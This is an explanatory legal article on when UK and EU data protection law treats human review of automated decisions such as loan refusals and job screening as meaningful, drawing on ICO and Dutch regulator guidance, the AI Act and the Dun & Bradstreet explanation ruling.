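# Human review of automated decisions, and how regulators' guidance shapes practice before it is final

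## What counts as an automated decision, and when does the law require a human?

Automated decision-making (ADM) means making a decision that has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, with no meaningful human involvement. Banks use it to grant or refuse credit, employers to sift job applications, and public bodies to calculate benefits. Data protection law in the European Union and the United Kingdom either prohibits ADM except in certain cases or requires safeguards for it. Under both systems, much depends on what a human does before or after the decision takes effect.

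Suppose someone applies for a loan on a bank's website, and a scoring system compares their answers and repayment history with those of past borrowers and refuses the loan within seconds. Because nobody at the bank has read the application, the refusal is automated decision-making (ADM). It would have fallen outside the ADM rules if a loan officer had studied the file and the score and had the power to lend anyway. If the officer merely clicks "confirm" on every score without weighing it, which is called rubber-stamping, the decision is still legally an automated one.

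Statutes cover the difference between those two officers in very few words. Regulators try to fill in the rest with guidance, which is their published reading of the law and is not itself law. In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, published draft guidance on ADM on 31 March 2026 and took comments until 29 May (ICO, 2026). Its publication plan scheduled the final version for winter 2026, and *AdTech 3.0* (2026), its 13 November report on online advertising, still described the ADM guidance as forthcoming.

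### The three-part test

The ADM rules apply only when a system makes a decision about a person, the decision is significant, and the decision is solely automated. The sophistication of the technology is irrelevant. In *What is ADM?* (2026), part of the draft guidance, the ICO points out that a system can fall under the rules without using any artificial intelligence, while a generative AI tool that summarises a meeting will usually fall outside them. The ICO also wants organisations to consider the three conditions together, because a mistake about one leads to mistakes about the others. For example, if a bank treats the refusal letter that a clerk posts as the decision, it will find a human in the process, even though the significant decision was made earlier, when the system scored the applicant without human review.

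Neither the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) nor the UK version defines a decision. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) interprets the word broadly as a conclusion or outcome, reached after consideration or analysis, that may influence what someone does next or engage a person's rights. Applying a rule that a human has already set does not qualify. A shop that accepts some payment cards and rejects others made its decision when it chose the cards. A lettings platform that analyses a person's rental history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour, and then blocks the lease, is making a decision because it is judging the person. The law firm Slaughter and May counts this distinction among the draft's helpful clarifications, but many cases fall between the two examples. A bank that rejects everyone below a fixed income is applying a rule that a human set in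 advance, as the shop does, but it is also applying that rule to personal information and denying people credit as a result.

A decision is significant if it produces a legal effect or a "similarly significant" one. Legal effects are easier to identify and include a refused visa, a tax bill, a penalty or the award of a benefit. The ICO gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without meaningful human involvement as examples of similarly significant effects. It asks organisations to consider the effect on a person's finances, work, health, education, housing, access to essential services, reputation, behaviour and choices. Film recommendations on a video service will rarely reach that level, but a children's game that profiles its players to keep them playing probably will. Slaughter and May expect the inclusion of behaviour and choices, which covers dynamic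 pricing, to bring more kinds of business under the rules.

Significance also varies from person to person, which makes it hard to judge at scale. The same outcome may be trivial for most customers and serious for a few. The ICO says an organisation should apply the safeguards to all of its decisions unless it can confidently identify the people significantly affected.

Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is "solely automated" if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", so not just any human contact with the process takes a decision outside the rules. In one ICO example, a factory's algorithm predicts each worker's productivity and sets the pay for every shift, and nobody reviews or adjusts the result. This is ADM. In another, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to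 issue a warning. The warning falls outside the rules because the manager's involvement is meaningful. Designing the system does not count as involvement, since the designers finish their work long before any particular person's case comes up. Typing in the data does not count either.

Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must also consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of things like a person's reliability, economic situation or performance at work. According to the ICO, this matters because profiles are often complex, and a reviewer may be unable to explain or challenge them. The ICO's other criteria include the reviewer's authority, training and real ability to change the outcome.

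### Before the decision and after it

The legal effect of human review depends on when it happens. Meaningful human involvement comes before the organisation applies the decision to the person, while somebody can still change it, and it takes the decision out of the rules on automated decision-making. Human intervention is a safeguard that comes afterwards, when a person who has received an automated decision can have a human look at it again.

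Having a human review a decision after someone challenges it does not count as human involvement in making that decision. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank uses profiling to decide in real time whether to offer customers a higher credit limit. No human looks at a case unless the customer challenges the outcome, so the bank is carrying out ADM.

Involvement beforehand also takes more staff time than intervention afterwards. Staff must review every application, not just the contested ones, because the ICO does not accept spot checks, since unchecked cases have had no human involvement. A lender with many applicants will therefore tend to prefer full automation with safeguards wherever the law permits it. Where the law forbids it, the lender has a motive to add a token reviewer and call the result a human decision, and much of the argument over the word "meaningful" comes from that motive.

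The 2025 Act sets different terms for the police and the intelligence services. Police and other law enforcement bodies may withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement, whether or not the person asks. The threshold for human involvement is far lower for the intelligence services, whose processing counts as "entirely automated" only if it gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision. An opportunity that nobody uses appears to be enough under that wording, so the officer clicking "confirm" would meet the threshold.

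### From a French statute to Article 22

The rule began in France in the 1970s, after a news report revealed SAFARI, a government plan to link the state's records on each citizen through a single identifier. Djeffal (2020) traces its history from there in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*. The government's 1976 draft bill barred wholly automated decisions in courts and public administration, and parliament extended the bar to private bodies. Automated decisions were still mostly in the future, but the legislators had noticed "crime coefficients" in the United States and worried about a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer". They also conceded that human decisions could be wrong.

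Parliament settled the wording in December 1977, and the law followed in 1978. Article 2 of the final text, in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), sets a stricter rule for courts than for officials and companies. Courts could not base any decision that appraised a person's behaviour on an automated profile. Officials and companies could not use such a profile as the *only* basis ("seul fondement") for a decision of that kind, but they could use one alongside other things. Article 3 gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

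Few countries followed France at first. The Council of Europe's Convention 108 of 1981, the first international treaty on data protection, had no rule on automated decisions until its members modernised it in 2018. The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 spread the French idea, because every member state had to write the Directive's Article 15 into national law. The European Commission had started with an unqualified prohibition, and the European Parliament added exceptions. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) calls the result a "qualified right" not to be subject to certain automated decisions. A decision could still go ahead in connection with a contract or under a law that authorised it. Consent was not an exception, because the Commission had rejected it.

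Djeffal also quotes the Commission's explanation of its 1992 draft. The Commission worried that the output of sophisticated software had "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character" and that a human decision-maker might give it too much weight. This is an early description of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny. A rule against *solely* automated decisions is an odd remedy for it, because the Commission was worried about a human who takes part in the decision but defers to the software.

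The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, replaced the Directive's Article 15 with Article 22. Article 22 kept the word "solely", added explicit consent to the exceptions, and named human intervention as a safeguard. The Directive had required only suitable measures, such as letting people put their point of view.

### Prohibition in the EU, permission in the UK

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Djeffal records a dispute over whether this is a right that someone has to invoke or a prohibition that binds the controller from the start (the controller is the organisation that decides why and how personal data are used, and is responsible for the decision). On the first view, a bank may automate its refusals until an applicant objects. Regulators have taken the second view, and Article 22 is usually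 described as a prohibition with three exceptions. Data Protection People's *How the Data (Use and Access) Act Is Changing Data Protection Law* lists them as they stood in the UK's version of the article: consent, permission in law, and necessity for a contract between the person and the business. An EU controller that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must set out suitable safeguards.

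The UK kept this model after leaving the EU but replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026, the date set by *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026*. The ICO describes the result as "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. A controller no longer needs to fit its ADM into one of three exceptions, but it needs a lawful basis for using the data, as it does for any processing. It must also provide information about the decision, a way to make representations, human intervention on request, and a way to contest the outcome. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new provisions do not apply to earlier decisions.

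The change may be small for the loan applicant. A bank in the EU can often argue that an automated credit check is necessary for entering into the loan contract, and it must then offer the applicant human intervention. The difference is larger where no contract requires the automation and consent is doubtful, as when an employer screens job applicants, who are hardly free to refuse. In the EU that employer needs a human in the decision or a law that authorises the automation, while in the UK it may automate the decision and have a human review it on request.

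Two prohibitions remain in the UK, both in Article 22B. The first covers special category data, which is sensitive information such as health, ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation. A controller may not take a significant decision by ADM based even partly on such data unless the person has explicitly consented to all the processing on which the decision is based, or there are reasons of substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. A single health field in a scoring model is enough to trigger this restriction. The second prohibits a controller from leaving a significant decision to a system alone if any part of the processing behind it relies on "recognised legitimate interests", a list of pre-approved public-interest purposes for which a controller can use data without weighing the effect on the people concerned.

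### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also requires human oversight, and people easily confuse it with Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 14 regulates a product. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override the output. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the high-risk list in the Act's Annex III includes employment and credit assessment, so both articles can apply to the same loan.

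Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made without a human, while Article 14 of the AI Act governs how high-risk systems are designed. If a loan officer properly weighs each application, the bank's decisions fall outside Article 22, but the scoring system is still high-risk and its design must still comply with Article 14. A system that fully complies with Article 14 does not give the bank permission to decide without a human. Article 14 also does not entitle a refused applicant to have anyone look at the case again.

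Article 14 does not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems, but an amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, moved that date to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to the European standards bodies, which missed two deadlines for the technical standards meant to show companies how to comply. A scoring system already on the market by December 2027 falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

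### Who writes the rules

The European Parliament and the Council wrote the short provisions in the GDPR and the AI Act, and the UK Parliament wrote those in Articles 22A to 22D. Article 22D also gives the Secretary of State an unusual power to make regulations declaring that certain kinds of cases do or do not have meaningful human involvement, or that certain kinds of decisions do or do not have a similarly significant effect. Both Houses of Parliament must approve these regulations, which could settle a question that the regulator has covered in pages of guidance.

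Courts decide what the texts mean when someone brings a dispute. *France*, an article by the law firm Rödl & Partner, describes a dispute from Austria. After a refusal, a man asked the Austrian data protection authority to make a company explain how it had evaluated him. The authority ordered an explanation, the company withheld part of it as a trade secret, and a Vienna court referred the matter to the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose reading of the GDPR binds every member state. UK courts have the final say on the UK's version of the GDPR.

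National authorities handle complaints, investigate, impose fines and publish guidance. Two of them, the ICO and the Dutch Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), have written at length on what a human reviewer has to do. The EU's authorities agree common guidelines in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which in 2018 took over the guidelines on automated decisions that its predecessor had drafted in 2017. The ICO has had no seat on the board since Brexit. Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the ICO to prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and ADM, as summarised in Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Act (Code of Practice) Regulations enter into force*. A statutory code has more legal weight than ordinary guidance.

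## When is human involvement "meaningful"?

Article 22 of the GDPR refers only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and the phrase "meaningful human involvement" does not appear in the regulation. Regulators added the word "meaningful" in their guidance so that a company could not escape the article by having someone click "confirm". The UK Parliament put the word into Article 22A in 2025 but did not define it, so its meaning comes mostly from the EU guidelines of 2018, the AP's guidance of 2025 and the ICO's draft of March 2026.

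The definition matters a great deal to the person the decision affects. Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that the UK safeguards in Article 22C do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where AI materially influences the outcome. An applicant whose loan officer weighed the score and agreed with it therefore has no right to a further review. If the test for meaningful involvement were too easy to pass, some applicants would get no real human review, either before or after the decision.

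### Authority, competence and all the relevant data

The oldest and shortest of the three tests comes from the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), which the EU's data protection authorities revised in February 2018. It requires oversight of a decision to be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

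Human involvement is meaningful only if the reviewer has the authority to depart from the automated result, the competence to assess it, and information beyond the result itself. A bank clerk who needs a manager's permission to depart from a credit score lacks the authority, and one who may depart from it but knows nothing about lending lacks the competence. Even an experienced loan officer with full powers cannot review the decision meaningfully if the screen shows only the score.

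The Working Party also ruled out "fabricating human involvement". Its example is an employee who routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without actually influencing the result. By contrast, a decision is not solely automated if a system makes a recommendation and a human "reviews and takes account of other factors" before deciding. The guidelines do not specify how long the review should take or how many other factors the reviewer should consider.

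### The ICO's five criteria

The ICO kept these elements in its 2026 draft and added to them. Under the draft, the human should:

- assess and review the decision at a point where this can have a real impact on the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
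- take into account the relevant data and factors on which the decision was based.

Influence and authority are different, and a reviewer can have one without the other. For example, a recruiter may have the authority to overrule any rejection but no practical way to influence what happens to the candidate, because the system has already filled every interview slot. The list of criteria is also non-exhaustive, so an organisation that meets all five has a good argument that its human involvement is meaningful, but no guarantee.

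The ICO requires more competence of reviewers than the Working Party did, since they must understand the system as well as the subject. But it may require them to consider less information. The Working Party wrote of "all the relevant data", whereas the ICO's fifth criterion covers the data and factors "on which the decision was based". Read literally, that could mean only what the system used.

The reviewer should apply the criteria to every decision about a person before it takes effect, so spot checks, later reviews and the work of a system's designers do not count as meaningful involvement. A clerk who types in an application handles an individual case before the decision, but this does not count either, because the clerk supplies facts and makes no judgement.

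The ICO advises organisations to keep a record of how the human was involved in the decision. The Article 29 Working Party said controllers should record the degree of human involvement, and the stage at which it happens, in the data protection impact assessment they must write before starting any high-risk processing. Because an impact assessment describes only what a bank intends its loan officers to do, records of actual cases are needed to show whether they did it.

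In its response to a letter from the AP about its automated selection tools, the Dutch tax office (Belastingdienst) lists three concerns the regulator had raised. One was that meaningful human involvement did not always follow a selection, or that the office had not yet been able to show that it did.

### The AP's four chapters

Both of these tests mainly describe the reviewer. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) devotes most of its guidance to the conditions in which the reviewer works, on the view that a capable person can fail because of a bad screen, a tight quota or a nervous employer. It put a draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention*, out for consultation in March 2025 and published the final text that July. The draft's four chapters contain explanations, examples and questions for the people who design a review process and for the "assessors" who carry it out, but it is expressly not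 a checklist.

The chapter on human factors covers what a person can add to an algorithm. An assessor may realise that an alarming sum in a fraud check comes from a misplaced comma, or that an address field is empty because the person lives at a protected address. The AP wants assessors to be able to look for such things, if necessary by contacting the person. If they can't, it warns, the decision could still count as solely automated. The final text also requires assessors to consider factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). This duty is wider than the ICO's fifth criterion, if that criterion is read literally.

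People may defer to an algorithm's score because their own judgement is harder to explain than a number. The AP gives the example of an interviewer who thinks a candidate lacks leadership qualities, then sees that an algorithm has given the candidate a 9 for leadership based on a cover letter. The interviewer may give way, even though their impression may be better founded. The AP also concedes that people have their own biases, which in some cases is a reason to use an algorithm.

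Technology and design can influence assessors before they have read anything. A risk score in red suggests fraud where there is none. A score of 0.5 means little to someone who does not know what produced it or how other people scored. The order of information also matters because people tend to hold on to what they see first. An assessor who opens a file and sees the label "potential fraudster" will read the rest in that light. The AP suggests varying the presentation and including control questions to keep the work from becoming routine. Designers can also add randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select, so that assessors cannot assume that everyone in the queue belongs there.

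The chapter on process covers timing, workload, authority and support. Neither the Working Party's test nor the ICO's five criteria include workload, though it may determine whether a reviewer can meet them. The AP sets no minimum time per decision, because the right amount depends on the context, but it says that less time makes the involvement less meaningful. It also distinguishes formal authority from practical authority. In one of its examples, a monitoring system emails a manager that an employee is underperforming. The manager sees at once that the alert concerns the wrong employee, but has never received instructions for changing anything in the system.

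The last chapter, on governance, is about keeping responsibility with the organisation. Controllers should document their policy, involve assessors in the design, train them, and test whether the review works. Several respondents to the draft worried about blame. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' summary of their comments, *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), includes a warning that errors often result from wider choices for which individual assessors then take responsibility. The assessors' presence can make a system look legitimate while making it harder to hold anyone to account.

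The AP's approach fits real workplaces better than a short list of criteria does, but it leaves a legal problem. Its draft treats meaningfulness as a matter of degree that depends on how much time, context and freedom the reviewer has. Under Article 22, however, a decision is either solely automated or it is not. The AP does not say how meaningful the involvement must be, so a company that has conscientiously answered all the draft's questions may still not know whether its decisions count as solely automated.

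### Reviewers who cannot see how the system works

All three regulators require reviewers to be competent, which is difficult when nobody can fully explain the system. In *Automated Decision Making*, a 2019 post on the ICO's blog, Binns and Gallo wrote that automation bias and a "lack of interpretability" could each make a complex AI system solely automated even with a human reviewer. Reviewers who cannot make sense of an output are inclined to accept it.

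The legal blog Data Protection Report concluded from the post that many machine learning systems might not allow the kind of human involvement the ICO had in mind, and would therefore count as solely automated whatever their owners did. Some respondents to the AP's draft said much the same. The AP considers meaningful involvement easier to arrange for systems that follow fixed rules, but it does not rule it out for machine learning, because researchers are developing ways to explain individual outputs. In 2019, the ICO suggested providing such explanations, along with a confidence score beside each output.

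How much a reviewer needs to know about the model depends largely on how they use its output. A loan officer who reads the whole application and forms a view before looking at the score can reach a real decision without knowing how the model works. An officer who starts from the score and looks for reasons to depart from it needs to know when the model tends to go wrong. The AP recognises this difference when it asks whether assessors could make the decision without the algorithm, and notes that those who lack insight into it would essentially have to redo the whole evaluation. The ICO's criterion does not distinguish between the two cases, so even an officer who does all the work independently should understand the system's logic.

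UK public authorities may face a further duty even when human involvement is meaningful. Under a 1976 House of Lords judgment known as *Tameside*, a public decision-maker must take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed to answer the question before them. Huq argues that an official who relies substantially on an AI recommendation should also inquire whether the system is suitable and reliable. But the courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries it made.

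### The late employee and the payment card

The ICO accepts an HR manager's warning to a late employee as a human decision because the manager reviewed the clocking-in data first. In a similar example from the AP, an algorithm marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in later than colleagues, but a human assessor notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment that day.

The two examples differ in what the human knows. If the HR manager sees only the clocking-in times, the review can confirm that the employee was late, which the system had already established, but it cannot reveal that the employee was at the dentist. The manager would probably satisfy a literal reading of the ICO's fifth criterion, but would have more difficulty with the Working Party's "other factors" and the AP's insistence on individual circumstances. The warning is much easier to defend if the manager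 can find out why the employee was late and is free to decide against it.

If company policy instead obliges the manager to issue a warning after the fifth late arrival, the manager has no discretion and the involvement is no longer meaningful. But the company could reply that management, not the system, made the decision when it wrote the policy. This is the same argument as in the ICO's payment card example, with the policy in place of the shop's list of cards.

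The card example is consistent with the ICO's position on designers, even though the shopkeeper, like the designer of a scoring model, acts before any customer arrives and cannot alter a specific outcome. The shop never needs to prove human involvement because, in the ICO's view, the till makes no decision about anyone. A scoring model evaluates each person when their case comes up, so there is a decision, and a human has to be involved in it.

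The EU guidelines draw the line elsewhere. The Article 29 Working Party describes speeding fines imposed purely on the evidence of speed cameras as automated decision-making, though not necessarily profiling. A speed limit is a rule set in advance just as clearly as a list of payment cards is. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' draft also covers algorithms that follow simple "if X, then Y" rules, but it does not help with the prior question of what a decision is. *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the regulator's press release for the final guidance, lists that question among those left unanswered.

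This could affect recruitment. An employer that automatically rejects delivery drivers without a driving licence is applying a fixed rule, and the ICO accepts that employers may use algorithms to filter on predetermined and specific criteria. An employer that automatically rejects anyone with less than three years' experience can argue that it is also applying a fixed rule, although more good candidates will lose out. If that argument succeeds, a crude cut-off falls outside the UK rules on ADM, while a more careful scoring model is subject to them. An employer who wanted to avoid both human review and the safeguards would then have a reason to choose the cruder method.

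### Red, amber and green candidates

In the hardest of the ICO's examples, the reviewer appears to have everything the criteria require. The example comes from *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment that the ICO published while its consultation was open. A tool scores each job candidate red, amber or green. The recruiting manager can see the scores and read each candidate's answers, and has been trained to review all of them. In practice, the manager concentrates on the green candidates, may read some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them.

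The ICO concludes that the manager rubber-stamped the red rejections, so they were solely automated. The manager had the authority to progress a red candidate and access to the relevant data, and acted before the employer sent any rejection, but did not weigh the applications. A job description and a training certificate therefore prove very little, because they show only what a reviewer could do.

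In a contrasting example, a recruiter goes through all the scores, profiles and answers, looks at additional material such as CVs, and then decides on each candidate. This counts as meaningful human involvement, even though the recruiter has the tool's ranking and may well agree with most of it. The ICO adds that human involvement can itself be a safeguard, but only if every candidate gets it, including those with low scores.

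The AP's chapters help to explain the first manager's behaviour. The colour red suggests a conclusion, the tool puts the applications in order of priority, and a manager with many applications saves time by following that order. An employer could hide the colours until the manager has read the answers. That would probably do more than another training session telling managers to read everything, though managers would lose most of the time the tool was meant to save.

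### What full review would cost

To illustrate how much time is involved, suppose 1,000 people apply and the tool marks 200 green, 300 amber and 500 red. The manager reads all the green applications and half the amber ones, and glances at the red ones.

| Score | Applicants | Read properly | Not read properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Amber | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| Red | 500 | 0 | 500 |
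| Total | 1,000 | 350 | 650 |

If the manager really weighs everything they read, 350 of the 1,000 decisions have meaningful human involvement. Reading the other 650 applications for four minutes each would take about 43 hours, nearly tripling the 23 or so hours the manager has already spent. Having a colleague check one in ten of the unread applications would take a little over four hours, but would leave 585 people with automated decisions.

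The amber group is the hardest to classify. Two amber candidates may receive identical rejection letters on the same day, even though the manager read one candidate's answers and nobody read the other's. In the UK, only the candidate whose answers went unread has the right to human intervention under Article 22C. Neither candidate can tell whether she has that right, and the employer can't either unless the manager kept a record for each application.

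UK employers can avoid the 43 hours by applying the safeguards instead, which may take much less time if few candidates challenge the result. But the ICO does not allow them to leave the process as it is and call all 1,000 decisions human.

In the EU, the 650 decisions are unlawful unless one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies. The Article 29 Working Party accepted that the volume of data can make routine human involvement impractical, as for a popular employer with tens of thousands of applications. It suggested that an automated first sift might then be necessary for entering into a contract, which is one of the exceptions, but it did not relax the meaning of human involvement. At four minutes each, 30,000 applications would take 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. The 650 decisions would take about 43 hours, so their employer would find it much harder to show that automation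 was necessary, because the exception does not apply where a less intrusive method would also work.

The AP has fined Uber almost €825 million, mainly for deactivating drivers' accounts by fully automated means, as the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports. Uber has appealed.

### Reviewers who always agree

Regulators cannot directly observe whether a reviewer has thought about a decision, so they look for indirect signs of rubber-stamping. In its 2019 post, the ICO suggested that organisations monitor how often reviewers agree with the system. As Data Protection Report summarises it, decisions may effectively be solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the output and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed it.

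Both halves of that condition are necessary, because agreement alone proves little. A reviewer should usually agree with a system that is usually right. If the recruitment tool misjudges 2% of candidates, a manager who reads 350 applications should find about seven mistakes. It would be suspicious if the manager never disagreed with the tool, but seven disagreements would not show that the manager had caught the tool's actual mistakes. The AP therefore treats the rate at which assessors reject the algorithm's output as a starting point for further investigation.

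It also proposes more direct tests. A controller can insert misleading data or false outputs to see whether assessors catch them, which the AP compares to mystery shopping. Assessors can also make some decisions before seeing the algorithm's output, so that the controller can compare the two. Unlike a time log or checklist, which only shows that someone was present, these tests show whether assessors are exercising judgement.

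However, monitoring reviewers can discourage them from overruling an algorithm. The AP describes Polish employment offices where a handbook told staff that the system recorded every change they made, including corrections to data. This helped to discourage staff from using their formal authority to overrule the algorithm. They rarely did so, for fear of punishment if they were wrong. The AP says controllers should check the quality of assessors' work without punishing them for mistakes, and should tell them so in training.

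## What must happen when someone asks for a human to look again?

In the UK, human intervention after an automated decision is one of four safeguards in Article 22C. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), a new chapter in the March draft, covers what a controller must do under each.

### The four safeguards in Article 22C

The first safeguard is information about the decision. The ICO interprets this as a duty to explain the particular outcome to the person affected, without waiting for a request. Repeating the general description in a privacy notice is not enough. The second safeguard is the chance to make representations, which means the person can give their point of view and supply anything the controller may have missed. The third is human intervention, a review by someone who could change the decision. Finally, the person must be able to contest the decision through a process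 for challenges or appeals.

The last three overlap. Someone who writes "my income is higher than your system thinks, please look again" is making representations, asking for human intervention and contesting the decision. The ICO accepts that people may do all three at once whenever they challenge a decision. It says little about contesting, only a few lines, and does not explain what an appeal should offer beyond the human review.

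Article 22(3) of the GDPR lists the same three rights in similar words but omits the right to information. The right to an explanation of the decision appears only in recital 71, in the regulation's non-binding preamble. People in the EU therefore rely on Articles 13 to 15, which entitle them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The UK has also kept those articles. The ICO explains in *What rights do people have?* (2026) that UK controllers must inform people when they first collect the data, when someone asks for their data, and when they carry out ADM. The lists in Article 22(3) and Article 22C are both minimums, and UK ministers can add to the UK list by regulation.

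### A refused loan, from notice to complaint

Suppose a woman applies to a UK bank for a £6,000 loan, and its system refuses her within seconds. The bank has already told her, in the privacy notice on the application form, that it automates these decisions using account history and a credit check. The refusal has to be more specific than the notice. In the ICO's loan example, a person might need to know what data the system processed, what period the data covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. The bank should also tell her whether it used profiling and whether another organisation's data influenced the result. In the same message, it must explain how she can respond.

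According to her notice, two missed payments reported by a credit reference agency counted most heavily against her. She has never missed a payment. The debts belong to someone with a similar name, so she asks for a review and attaches a letter from the lender concerned.

The bank must act without undue delay and within a month. It can take two more months if the applicant's request is complex or she has made several, but it must tell her so and explain why within the first month. If she needed the loan to replace the car she drives to work, a correct answer in the third month may be of little use to her. The ICO asks controllers to consider how far people can reverse or mitigate the effects of a decision in the time available, but it sets no shorter deadline for urgent cases.

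The reviewer does not need to hold any particular rank or work in a separate department. The ICO asks that they have much the same authority and training as someone meaningfully involved before a decision. But the reviewer should consider any evidence provided by the person who asked for the review, as well as the data the system used, which goes further than a literal reading of the ICO's fifth criterion for involvement.

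The extra evidence is essential in this case because a reviewer who looks only at the original data will find two missed payments and a score that follows from them. To make a fresh assessment, the reviewer has to read the letter, establish whose debts they are, and consider whether the bank would lend to someone with her income and a clean record. The bank may still refuse the loan, because the safeguard guarantees only a review that could change the outcome.

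The bank should record how the human reviewed the decision. The ICO also recommends a system with an audit trail of the key decision points, which would let the reviewer see where the missed payments entered the calculation. The chapter describes in detail what the first notice should contain, but has no similar list for the letter that follows the review. If the bank writes only that it has "reviewed and upheld" its decision, the applicant cannot tell whether anyone read her evidence.

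She can then complain to the ICO or go to court. A data protection regulator can examine whether the bank carried out a real review, but it does not decide who deserves credit, and it may not investigate her case in depth. According to DutchNews.nl's *Privacy complaints to Dutch watchdog jump 75% in a year* (2026), the Dutch regulator, the AP, stepped in on about a third of the complaints it received in 2025, usually by explaining the rules to an organisation or helping to resolve the problem. It carried out 29 deeper investigations into Dutch organisations that year.

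### Why review depends on explanation

The applicant knew which letter to send because the notice mentioned the missed payments. If the bank had written only that she did not meet its lending criteria, she could have asked for a review but would not have known what evidence to include, and the reviewer would have had the same data the system used.

The same reasoning underlies the Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Austrian trade-secret dispute. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet (D&B) indicated that the customer could not afford it. When the customer asked D&B how it had reached this result, it replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also supplied a score suggesting that the customer's credit standing was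 very good.

An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that D&B had not explained itself sufficiently. The city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that D&B had done enough, although D&B had disclosed nothing further. The customer challenged this decision before the Administrative Court in Vienna, which appointed an expert to determine what D&B had to disclose. The expert's list included the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to the customer for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted D&B to list the scores it had produced with the same method in the six months before and after, so that the customer could check the explanation.

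The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of an automated decision. This right exists mainly so that they can use their rights under Article 22(3), since people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The controller must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in a form the person can understand.

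The Court did not adopt the expert's list as the standard. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies the duty by itself, because most people could not use either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, a lender could tell an applicant that it would have approved the loan if her income had been €200 a month higher. That explanation would not have helped the woman with the stranger's debts unless it mentioned those debts. The Court held that people can check the accuracy of their data through the general right of access, which is also in Article 15.

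The word "actually" matters because D&B's account did not fit the outcome. If the assessment behind the refusal differed from the score D&B had disclosed, the company had to explain the difference. A plausible description of how such systems usually work would not be enough.

### Trade secrets

Under the Court's ruling, a company that wants to withhold part of an explanation because it considers the information a trade secret must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally ruled out access wherever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court found this incompatible with the GDPR because the interests must be weighed case by case.

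This is a sensible compromise, because a company may have a legitimate interest in its scoring method and a customer has no other way to check whether an explanation is false. But it only helps people willing to take the dispute to an authority or a court. The customer had already won in 2019, and more than five years later the Vienna court still had to decide what D&B must disclose in a dispute over a €10 phone contract.

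### General and specific explanations

The AP published draft guidelines on explanations in April 2026 and planned to finalise them later in the year. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) describes the draft's central distinction between general and specific explanations. A general explanation covers the decision-making process, including all the categories of data it may use and the overall weight of each factor. Controllers should always provide this without being asked, usually before the decision. A specific explanation, which controllers should provide on request, covers the data used in one person's decision, the weight each factor had, any intermediate scores, and how the data relate to the outcome.

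The ICO would have organisations give a refused applicant in the UK the specific explanation with the decision, while an applicant in the Netherlands may have to ask for the explanation first and the review afterwards. The AP narrows this difference by recommending explanations in layers, the first of which should state the decision, the person's rights and the data that mattered most.

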